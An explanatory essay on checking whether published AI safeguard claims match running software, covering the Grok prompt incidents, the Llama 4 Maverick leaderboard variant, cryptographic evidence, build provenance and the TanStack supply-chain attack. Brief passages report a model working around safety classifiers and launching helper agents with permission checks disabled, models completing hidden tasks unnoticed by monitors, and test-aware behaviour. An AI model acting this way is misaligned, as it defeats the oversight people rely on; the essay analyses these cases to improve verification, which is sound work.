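# Verifying that claims about deployed AI safety controls match the running software

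## How a published safeguard can differ from the one in use

An AI agent is a language model that can act on someone's behalf, for example by opening files, running commands or sending email. Ordinary software around the model supplies its instructions, passes its requests to other programs and limits what it can access. The model and this software together form an agent system. Developers build safety measures into these systems. Many are guardrails, which are components that check, block or alter an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Developers describe these measures in contracts, policy pages and system cards (safety documents that accompany a release).

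Almost no outsider can observe a guardrail running, because the system sits on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and users see only its replies. A statement such as "a classifier screens every tool call" also contains several claims (which program it is, what source it came from, that it ran, that it ran on every call, that it works), and none of them can be verified from the statement alone. Often developers don't publish even a statement. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four agents in an index of 30 publish a system card specific to the agent. For 25 of the 30, they disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 they give no data from outside testing.

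### Where a safeguard can sit

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides a deployed system into components, at least seven of which can contain safeguards.

A safeguard can be part of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the refusal is then spread across billions of weights, and nobody can identify it by inspecting them. A safeguard can also be written into the system prompt, plain text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Anyone with access can read that text and edit it in a minute. Guardrail programs are separate software. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists two that the company gives away: Llama Guard, a language model that checks inputs and outputs against a list of hazards, and Prompt Guard, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions.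 Meta adds that developers find such tools most effective when they tailor them, so a developer who reports using Llama Guard hasn't specified which version or which rules.

Tool permissions determine what an agent can do. An agent without access to a payment system cannot make a payment, even if an attacker persuades it to try. Configuration switches turn filters on and off and set their thresholds. Request routing determines which model version and which filters handle a given customer's requests. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an engineer can redirect live traffic to another version without altering any model file. Much of a system may also consist of services that other companies run, such as search or a hosted model, and those companies can change them without notice.

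Guardrails block and rewrite responses, so the whole system can behave very differently from the bare model, and testing the model alone does not show what the product will do. A model's name is also a poor guide to which version is running. Engineers often reduce the numerical precision of a model's weights to make it cheaper to serve, a step called quantization. The quantized model keeps the old name but answers some questions differently.

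### Who is looking, and what they can see

Ordinary users see replies and whatever the developer chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that two of eight leading developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main products. Anthropic's published prompts covered the Claude website and mobile apps but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The programmer Simon Willison had also reported that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

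A business that builds on an API knows more because it writes some of the prompts and guardrails itself and can record every response. But it cannot see what software the provider runs under the model name.

Outside evaluators get the deepest access, though often to a different system from the one on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final launch candidates, and offered some of them a "helpful-only" version with no safety training and no filters. Google DeepMind also offered access with the filters off. At both companies the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators test without filters to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, but these tests can't show whether the filters run in production. The UK AI Security Institute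 could examine the safeguards more directly, because OpenAI showed it prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the monitor models, though prototypes may differ from the safeguards that are later deployed.

Regulators mostly receive documents. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, signatories are supposed to include the system prompt in a report on the model. The law may punish a false report, but regulators are still relying on the operator's own description of its server.

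### Grok's missing line

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about a photograph of a dog. xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced, was that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It had some trust to win back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts an incident in February, when xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for prompt changes that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation.

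In July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI traced these to a software update on the night of 7 July that brought "deprecated" instructions back into use for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI held responsible, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and did not find it.

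The case is easy to misread because xAI did publish a similar line. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated its public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone who checked GitHub that week would have found a plausible cause of Grok's offensive posts and could have stopped looking.

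The missing line does not prove that xAI hid anything. xAI said the old instructions came from code upstream of the bot, which a folder of current prompts might not have covered. Willison attributed the gap to xAI copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged the company to update the public copy automatically with each deployment. The public copy was not always out of date. Within days, Willison (2025) was quoting new prompt changes from it, which xAI had made to stop Grok from picking up an identity from search results. Still, it should worry a verifier that outsiders learned of the missing line because xAI told them.

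Even a perfect archive of prompts would cover only one of the seven components. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that some other control was responsible, perhaps further training of the model, but nobody outside xAI could confirm this or rule it out.

### The Maverick that nobody could download

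The second case involves the same kind of mismatch, but in a claim about quality rather than a safeguard. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. In the same sentence, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model that people could download.

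The experimental entry stood second on the leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons and, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a version customised to please human voters. It also added the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The thirty-place gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because score differences between neighbouring models are often tiny, but the two entries were still different models under the same name.

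The leaderboard's rules allowed this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there in a single month before the release, and found no guarantee that a version on the public leaderboard matched the one available to the public. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants also inflates the reported score. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value.

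LMArena could expose the difference because Meta had released the ordinary Maverick's weights, which let third parties run the model and repeat the measurement. They can't do this with a guardrail that exists only on a developer's servers, because they have no copy to run.

### Error, drift and deception

If xAI's account is right, Grok's July failure happened because the company mistakenly ran a different set of instructions from the one it intended. In the May incident, someone deliberately edited the prompt, but xAI's published policy still described what the company intended.

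A description that was accurate at launch can go out of date without any single mistake. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system in which, within two weeks, one team rebuilds the document index, another tightens a guardrail and a third edits the system prompt. Nothing crashes and the dashboards show no problems, but the answers get worse and nobody can tell which change caused it. They also cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no older version to go back to.

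Deception means that the developer knows the description is false. Maverick is hard to classify because three words in a launch announcement are hard to call either concealment or candour. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed uneven early results on services that had not finished setting the model up, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, which makes his account weaker evidence. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

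Errors, drift and deception look alike from outside, because in each case the published description doesn't match the system's behaviour, but they need different remedies. Automatic publication would catch many errors, and a record of exactly which versions produced each response would catch most drift. Neither would stop a developer who is willing to lie, because the developer runs the publishing script and keeps the record. To detect deception, a verifier needs evidence that the developer could not have forged.

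### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

Most such evidence rests on four tools, all much older than AI agents.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as a given one. If xAI had given an auditor the hash of the prompt in use, the auditor could have compared it with the hash of the file on GitHub to see whether the two matched. The auditor would still have had to trust xAI that the hash came from the live prompt. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that a hash of model weights has a further limit, since it identifies the file but can't show how the model was trained.

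A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret number, the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the file's hash, a number computed from its contents, is 4. The developer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, which no longer matches. A forger who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but the developer may have signed a false statement.

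Signatures are also only as secure as the mathematics they rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, so anyone designing a long-lived scheme has a reason to use them.

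Checking a signature requires the right public key, and an impostor can publish a key under the developer's name. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain party. Suppose a guardrail file is signed with key C. A certificate signed with key B states that C belongs to the developer's release team, and another, signed with key A, states that B belongs to the developer. Key A came installed on the verifier's computer, so the computer can follow this certificate chain from the file up to A. The checking stops at key A, which is called the root of trust. If A's owner certifies an impostor, every check below A will still pass.

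The last tool, a transparency log, guards against a developer who publishes something and later removes it. It is a public record whose keeper can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection. For example, if a log has four entries, such as successive versions of a system prompt, they have hashes a, b, c and d. The keeper hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d together to get cd, and then ab and cd together to get a single value, the root. The keeper signs and publishes the root, and outsiders save a copy.

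Suppose the keeper wants to delete the second version. A tree built from the remaining three entries has a different root, and anyone who saved the old one can see that. The keeper might try to hide the deletion among new entries, so the keeper has to show that each new tree contains the old one. If versions five and six arrive, with hashes e and f, the new root must equal the hash of the old root joined with ef. The keeper supplies ef, and the outsider hashes it with the saved root and compares the result with the new root. If the second entry is missing, the keeper has no value to supply that makes the two match. Checking that a particular entry is present also takes little data. For the third version, an outsider can rebuild the root from the entry itself, d and ab, and in a log of a million entries about 20 hashes are enough.

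This works only if someone has saved the old root and the keeper shows everyone the same one. It also protects only what the developer put in. GitHub repositories already use hashes to chain their versions together, so anyone with an old copy of xAI's repository could have spotted a rewritten history. That check would not have helped in July 2025, because xAI had never added the line to the repository.

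## What a safeguard claim asserts

Hashes, signatures and logs can verify narrow claims, but safeguard claims are usually broad. Before anyone can gather evidence for a claim like "our agent has advanced safety filters", someone has to work out what would make it false.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, built a research agenda on that demand. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities, defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They did not ask for mathematical certainty and conceded that some important claims can't be verified at all. They proposed ten mechanisms for producing evidence, including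 third-party audits, audit trails and secure hardware. Some of the developers' promises they used as examples are much easier to check than others. An auditor could catch a company breaking its own written rules on data use, but would struggle to show that it had failed to act in "society's interests".

### Five propositions in one sentence

Suppose a company sells an agent that books travel, and tells its customers, "Every reply and tool call is checked by guardrail G, version 3.2, before it takes effect." The company publishes the source code (the text that programmers write, which a build turns into the file a computer runs) of every version of G. It also says that G blocks any payment the customer hasn't approved. The company's claim is better than most real ones because it names a program and a version, but it still contains five propositions, any one of which can be false while the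 other four are true.

Identity means that the program acting as the guardrail on the server is G 3.2, with the settings the claim covers. Suppose an engineer never finished the upgrade and the server still runs 3.1. The older version also comes from published source, examines everything and blocks unapproved payments just as well, so no customer loses money. But anyone who studied 3.2 to judge the agent has studied the wrong program. Settings are part of identity because G 3.2 with its payment rule switched off is not the product in the claim.

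Origin means that the running file was built from the published source with nothing added. Before building the 3.2 release, the company might add a few private lines of code that send a copy of each itinerary to an advertiser. The server would then run the official release, with the right hash, and G would still stop every unapproved payment, but nobody reading the public source would find the extra lines.

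Execution means that G finished checking a particular reply or tool call before it took effect, and that the rest of the system acted on its result. This can fail when G takes too long to check a complicated itinerary and the surrounding software "fails open", letting the booking through before the check finishes because engineers set it to avoid keeping customers waiting.

Coverage means that no reply or tool call has a route around G. It concerns only routes, not whether G ran on a particular booking. In the failing-open case, for example, every booking did go to G. Coverage fails if the company's telephone assistant has its own connection to the airlines that isn't linked to G. A customer who investigates a booking made on the website will find that G examined it, but will learn nothing about bookings made by telephone.

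Even the term "tool call" needs care because, as Wang (2026) points out in *CAVA*, the same action can appear as a typed command, a call to a software tool or an event in a web browser. The travel agent could buy a ticket through a booking tool or by clicking through the airline's website. If G inspects only the booking tool, the company can truthfully say that it checks every tool call even though some payments go unchecked. Agents can also find routes that nobody planned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, in internal use, sometimes worked around safety classifiers and very rarely launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, a figure that excludes any completions that escaped monitoring.

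Effectiveness means that G, when it runs, stops what the company says it stops, at the stated rate and in the stated conditions. A guardrail can meet every other part of the claim and still be ineffective. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for proving that a public guardrail had run. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe items in their test. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

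### From evidence to the claim

The argument for the travel company's claim needs six premises for five propositions because identity involves both the published code and the file on the server.

1. The public source code is the code of G 3.2. The company can sign it and enter it in a transparency log, so that everybody refers to the same text. Someone still has to read it to see whether it matches the description.
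2. The company built the file from that source. Build provenance, a signed record from the service that made the file, can support this, and so can an independent rebuild that produces an identical file.
3. The server loaded that file. The evidence here is remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware or its platform.
4. This reply passed through G before it took effect. If G runs in protected hardware, it can produce a signed statement that includes the reply's hash.
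5. All replies and tool calls do. Part of the support has to come from the system's design. For example, the airline connection might reject any request that lacks G's signature. Records and outside tests can then look for gaps.
6. G stops what the company says it stops. This takes testing, some of it by people who are trying to defeat G.

Strong evidence for one premise does not strengthen a weak one. A verifier who is 95% confident in each of the six premises should be only about 74% confident that all six are true (0.95^6), if the chances of error are independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the related mistake of examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

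The premise about all replies and tool calls is unusually hard to support, because a single exception makes it false. Even if an auditor picks 300 bookings at random and finds that G examined every one, 1% of all bookings could still be unchecked. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no unchecked bookings about one time in twenty. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a list supplied by the company. If that list omits telephone bookings, a larger sample won't show whether G examined them.

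Most of this evidence also goes out of date because deployed systems change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence have long written down arguments of this kind in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator may refuse to certify the system until the argument is convincing. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues borrowed from a widely used format called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence might be a test result or a design document, and an argument explains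 why the evidence supports the claim. Anything the writer states without justification is an assumption.

That last rule is probably the most useful for a verifier. If the travel company produced remote attestation and good test results but no evidence about routes around G, a properly written safety case would list coverage as an assumption, whereas the gap would be easy to miss in a brochure.

AI developers have begun to write this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's argument about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. They range from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to "Threat modeling is sufficient". This format lets a critic see which parts of the argument changed when Anthropic reviewed the claims for the release of Mythos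 5.1 in September. Anthropic judged the evidence for two sub-claims somewhat weaker, because its staff had used the new model less, and left four of the eight claims unchanged.

The same update shows how a claim about effectiveness can depend on identity. Anthropic tested whether models could complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on, against a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against an older monitor that used Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was deployed. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that the Opus 4.8 monitor is the one in operation, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for that.

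### Volkswagen's approved program

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. The software detected tests from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. In a laboratory, where the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

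This case shows that matching files do not prove a safeguard works. The approved cars and the cars on sale had the same program, which came from the manufacturer's own source and ran on every journey. An inspector who compared hashes would have found a match. Only the claim of effectiveness was false, and the official test could not reveal this because the test conditions triggered the good behaviour.

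Volkswagen had left the switch out of its application, so regulators had approved a description and not a program. This is why somebody has to compare G's source with what the company says about G. Checking the hash would not have revealed the omission, because the hash would have matched whether or not Volkswagen had disclosed the switch.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Testers of a guardrail can similarly send requests that look like those of normal customers. Public source code would have helped too, since a reader can find an explicit instruction to behave differently under test. Reading the code works much less well if the guardrail is itself a language model, because training could spread the same test-dependent behavior across its weights, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic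 lists as a limitation of its risk argument that models may recognize when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, more often than the company believes.

### What developers specified in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the company had added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions. The claimed coverage is nearly as broad as the travel company's.

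OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, gives the exceptions. OpenAI does not apply the monitor in its Chat Completions API, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. The two statements are consistent only if Astra makes no tool calls through that API, and OpenAI's wording does not rule out tool calls without reasoning. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so OpenAI acknowledges that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes", which means a travel company with this design could not honestly write "before it takes effect".

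These details make the system card much better than the overview, because a customer can learn from them which interface to avoid. The card is vaguer about the identity of the safeguards. It says OpenAI also runs a separate misuse monitor on "all conversations", but describes the monitor's second stage as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a model that anyone can download. Comparing hashes can't verify that description, because it only shows whether two files are identical. For effectiveness, the card cites the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones.

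The word "external" also limits OpenAI's claim. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards would probably have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and evaluation. The production safeguards were evidently not protecting the system involved, but that would not have made a claim about external products false.

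For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a probe that reads the model's internal activity, "screening all traffic", and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier that helps decide whether to block it. This description is clear about coverage, but the company adds that an older model takes over flagged requests "on most interfaces" and doesn't specify which ones. Fable and Mythos also have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a verifier could not tell from a hash of the weights which safeguards were on. Anthropic is more exact about effectiveness. It says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past the safeguards, and it defines severity by how much the technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Someone could disprove the company's claim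 by producing a jailbreak of that severity.

A precise percentage can still cover very little. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The figure also doesn't cover any other technique. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Fable with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", but "strong" is too vague for any observation to contradict.

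| Statement | Identity | Origin | Execution | Coverage | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Astra's misalignment monitor | Function only | No | Yes, including that it may act too late | Yes, with named exceptions | Only that it may miss cases |
| Anthropic on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | Function only | No | Order of the stages | Yes for the probe, "most interfaces" for the fallback | Yes, on a defined severity scale |
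| Poireault on Fable 5's new classifier | Function only | No | No | No | Yes, for one technique |
| Anthropic on Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these statements gives a version or hash for the guardrail, or identifies the source it came from. Developers have a good reason to keep the programs secret, since an attacker with a copy of a classifier could practise against it. OpenAI says it leaves such details out of its public summary and keeps them in an internal report. But a hash of a large program reveals practically nothing about its contents. A developer could publish the hash of a secret guardrail and show the program to an auditor, who could then check whether a file examined months later was the same program.

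## Build provenance: where a program came from

Build provenance records which build service made a file, from which source and by which steps. It is meant to show whether the file on the travel company's servers was built from the published source of guardrail G, which nobody can tell by looking at the file.

Most build records depend on three open projects. In-toto is a format for the record, and Sigstore is a service for signing and logging it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how hard the record would be to fake. One of the real attacks SLSA lists was on The Great Suspender, a browser extension. The attacker published a version that did not come from the expected source, and a build record would have exposed the mismatch to anyone who checked.

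### From a commit to a signed file

Suppose the company's engineers finish version 3.2 and save it as a commit, a snapshot of the whole source identified by a hash. They build releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on GitHub's computers. A workflow file in the repository lists the build steps. The service starts a temporary machine, fetches the commit, follows the steps and produces a file that the company can install on its servers.

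Next comes the record. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the name and hash of a file, and a predicate, which is whatever the signer asserts about that file. SLSA defines a predicate for builds. (Engineers call these statements attestations, but they are unrelated to the remote attestation of servers.) For G 3.2 the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Value for G 3.2 | What a verifier does with it |
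|---|---|---|
| Subject | guardrail-g-3.2, hash 9f2c… | Compares it with the hash of the actual file |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | Uses it to interpret the parameters |
| External parameters | The company's repository, main branch, release.yml | Compares them with the expected values |
| Internal parameters | Settings of GitHub's machine | Can skip them if GitHub is trustworthy |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit 7ad1…, downloaded libraries | Treats the list as possibly incomplete |
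| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | Looks it up in a list of trusted builders |
| Run details | Run number, start and finish times | Keeps them for investigations |

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted because whoever starts the build can choose them.

The record also needs a signature. Traditionally a developer kept one private key for years, and a thief who copied it could sign anything. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. While the release workflow is running, GitHub can give it an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token, a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and workflow. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to that workflow. The workflow signs the record and discards the private key.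 The signature goes into Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, so that a verifier can confirm years later that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.

The certificate therefore identifies a workflow, not a person. Any program that obtains the token during the build can sign as that workflow.

### What the verifier compares

According to SLSA, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Inspecting it requires a policy stating what to accept. For G, a verifier might accept a file only if GitHub's hosted machines built it from the company's public repository, using release.yml on the main branch and no other parameters. A checking tool verifies the provenance's signature, hashes the file, compares the result with the hash recorded in the provenance's subject field, and then checks the other fields against the policy.

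If engineers at the company that wanted to send itineraries to an advertiser added the private code on a laptop and built the file there, no trusted builder would have signed a record for it. If they built from a private copy of the repository, the record would have a valid signature but name the wrong repository. They could start the official workflow with a special option that adds the code, but that option should appear among the external parameters, and SLSA recommends that tools reject any parameter they don't recognise. If the builder is sound, the engineers would have to put the code in the public source, where anyone who looked could find it.

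A verifier can get the expected values by accepting the first version it sees and investigating any later change, by taking them from the developer, or by relying on a package system in which the package's name is the address of its source. Taking them from the developer works well against an outside attacker. When the developer is the party being checked, the verifier should at least record the values early, so that the developer can't quietly move its builds to another repository.

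The checking tool can also be wrong. Chainguard's security advisory *GHSA-r2xv-vpr2-42m9* describes a flaw in slsa-verifier, a tool for checking these records. Up to version 2.4.0, the tool would still report a pass if an attacker altered the package name in one of the two signed records that accompany a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The flaw was minor because the build record still had to be genuine, but an attacker could have used it to pass off an authentic old version, with known weaknesses, as a newer one. In G's case, a customer could have approved version 3.1 believing it was 3.2.

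### Build levels and the Source Track

SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels above zero, which means no guarantees at all.

At level 1, provenance exists but may be incomplete or unsigned, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". It still helps against honest mistakes, such as releasing a build of a commit that never reached the official repository.

At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, so a file swapped after the build won't match it. An impostor who uploads a package under a similar name can't produce provenance that points to the real project's source. Faking level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, but SLSA warns that the attack may be easy.

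Level 3 addresses tampering during the build. The platform has to prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and keep the signing secrets out of reach of the build steps that users write. The list of external parameters must also be complete. At lower levels the list can be a best effort, so it might omit the special option that adds the advertising code.

Level 3 does not protect against a compromised build platform or a malicious insider who runs it. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, got into the company's build platform and inserted their code during each build. For a safeguard claim, the obvious insider is the developer. If the travel company builds G on a platform that it owns, its administrators can reach the signing keys and write any commit they like into the record. The signature then adds little to the company's word, and the evidence would be much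 stronger if an independent host ran the build platform.

SLSA's verification rules address a different adversary, one who can start builds and publish packages but cannot change the source or act as an insider. SLSA acknowledges that it does not deal with organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It at least pushes the malicious code into public view when the software is open source, but it offers no solution when the source is closed. This matters a great deal for AI guardrails because developers usually keep their source code private. The public can learn almost nothing from a record that names a private commit, but an auditor with permission to read that commit can use the record to connect it to a file.

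The build levels also leave out how code got into the repository. Version 1.2 of the specification, the current one, covers this in a separate Source Track. SLSA's *Source* page sets four levels:

- Level 1 requires a version control system.
- Level 2 requires an unbroken history, with a record for each new revision of who changed it, when, and under which controls.
- Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches, for example that a change must pass certain tests.
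- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

These claims apply only from the revision at which a control began, and if someone switches the control off, that starting point resets. The organisation also decides whom to trust, so both reviewers may be employees of the developer. A level 4 repository could have blocked an edit like the one that bypassed review at xAI in May 2025, but only if the live prompt came from the repository, because it can't stop someone from editing text directly on a server.

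### How 84 malicious files got valid records

TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two for each package. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, reports that the malicious versions collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and private keys during installation. They also looked up other packages that the victim maintained and republished those with the same malicious code. The worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims, and its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reported that the breach had not gone beyond the company's GitHub environment.

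The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. SLSA's own account of the attack explains how.

TanStack had a workflow that automatically examined code changes proposed by outsiders. Because of a configuration mistake, it ran the proposed code with the privileges of TanStack's own repository. The attacker proposed a change containing code that altered a cache, where GitHub Actions stores downloaded packages to speed up later jobs. Without modifying the release workflow, the code saved the altered packages under the label that workflow would use to retrieve them.

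When the release workflow next ran, it loaded them, which put the attacker's code inside the official build. That code searched the memory of the process running the job, took the identity token and published straight to npm, skipping the workflow's own publishing step. Fulcio issued a real certificate because the token was real. The resulting records accurately named GitHub's hosted machines, TanStack's repository and its release workflow on the main branch.

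A policy like the one for G would have accepted every one of these files. Reading the records more closely wouldn't have helped, because SLSA's format doesn't include what a build reads from or writes to caches and relies on the builder to keep them clean.

According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, although several reports said that the packages had level 3. Level 3 forbids a build from planting entries in another build's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets or affecting the environment of a later build. The attack broke all of these rules, so a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this route. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is credible because the isolation rules were in the specification well before the attack.

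A project at level 3 still has to trust someone. On GitHub, a project currently reaches that level by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so it depends on whoever controls the shared one. According to SLSA, provenance at any level cannot show "whether what ran was the code the producer intended to run". If an attacker gets malicious code merged into the main branch, a level 3 platform will build it and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA also doesn't cover the configuration mistake that started the TanStack attack, and an attacker could have used that mistake to steal publishing passwords without touching a build.

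Other evidence could have exposed the attack. The two workflow runs that published malicious packages both failed, and an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source, on machines that didn't share the poisoned cache, would have produced a different file.

The malicious packages also listed a dependency on a commit in the attacker's fork, a personal copy of TanStack's repository. The dependency's address named TanStack's own repository, because GitHub serves commits from any fork under the original's address. The attacker therefore didn't need write access to TanStack's repository. A familiar repository name next to a commit hash is poor evidence that the maintainers accepted the commit. A verifier should also use the records at Source level 2 to check that the commit reached a protected branch.

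Provenance can help investigate an attack that it failed to prevent. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, used the build records and Sigstore's log to trace the first malicious packages to the project's own workflow rather than a stolen upload password, which considerably narrowed the search (PyPI, 2024).

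### When the guardrail is the malicious file

About five and a half hours after the TanStack packages appeared, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai on PyPI. Guardrails AI is a Python framework for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, and Cesarano and Monperrus use it as their example of guardrail software. According to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, the malicious version was 0.10.1. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Version 0.10.0 was unaffected.

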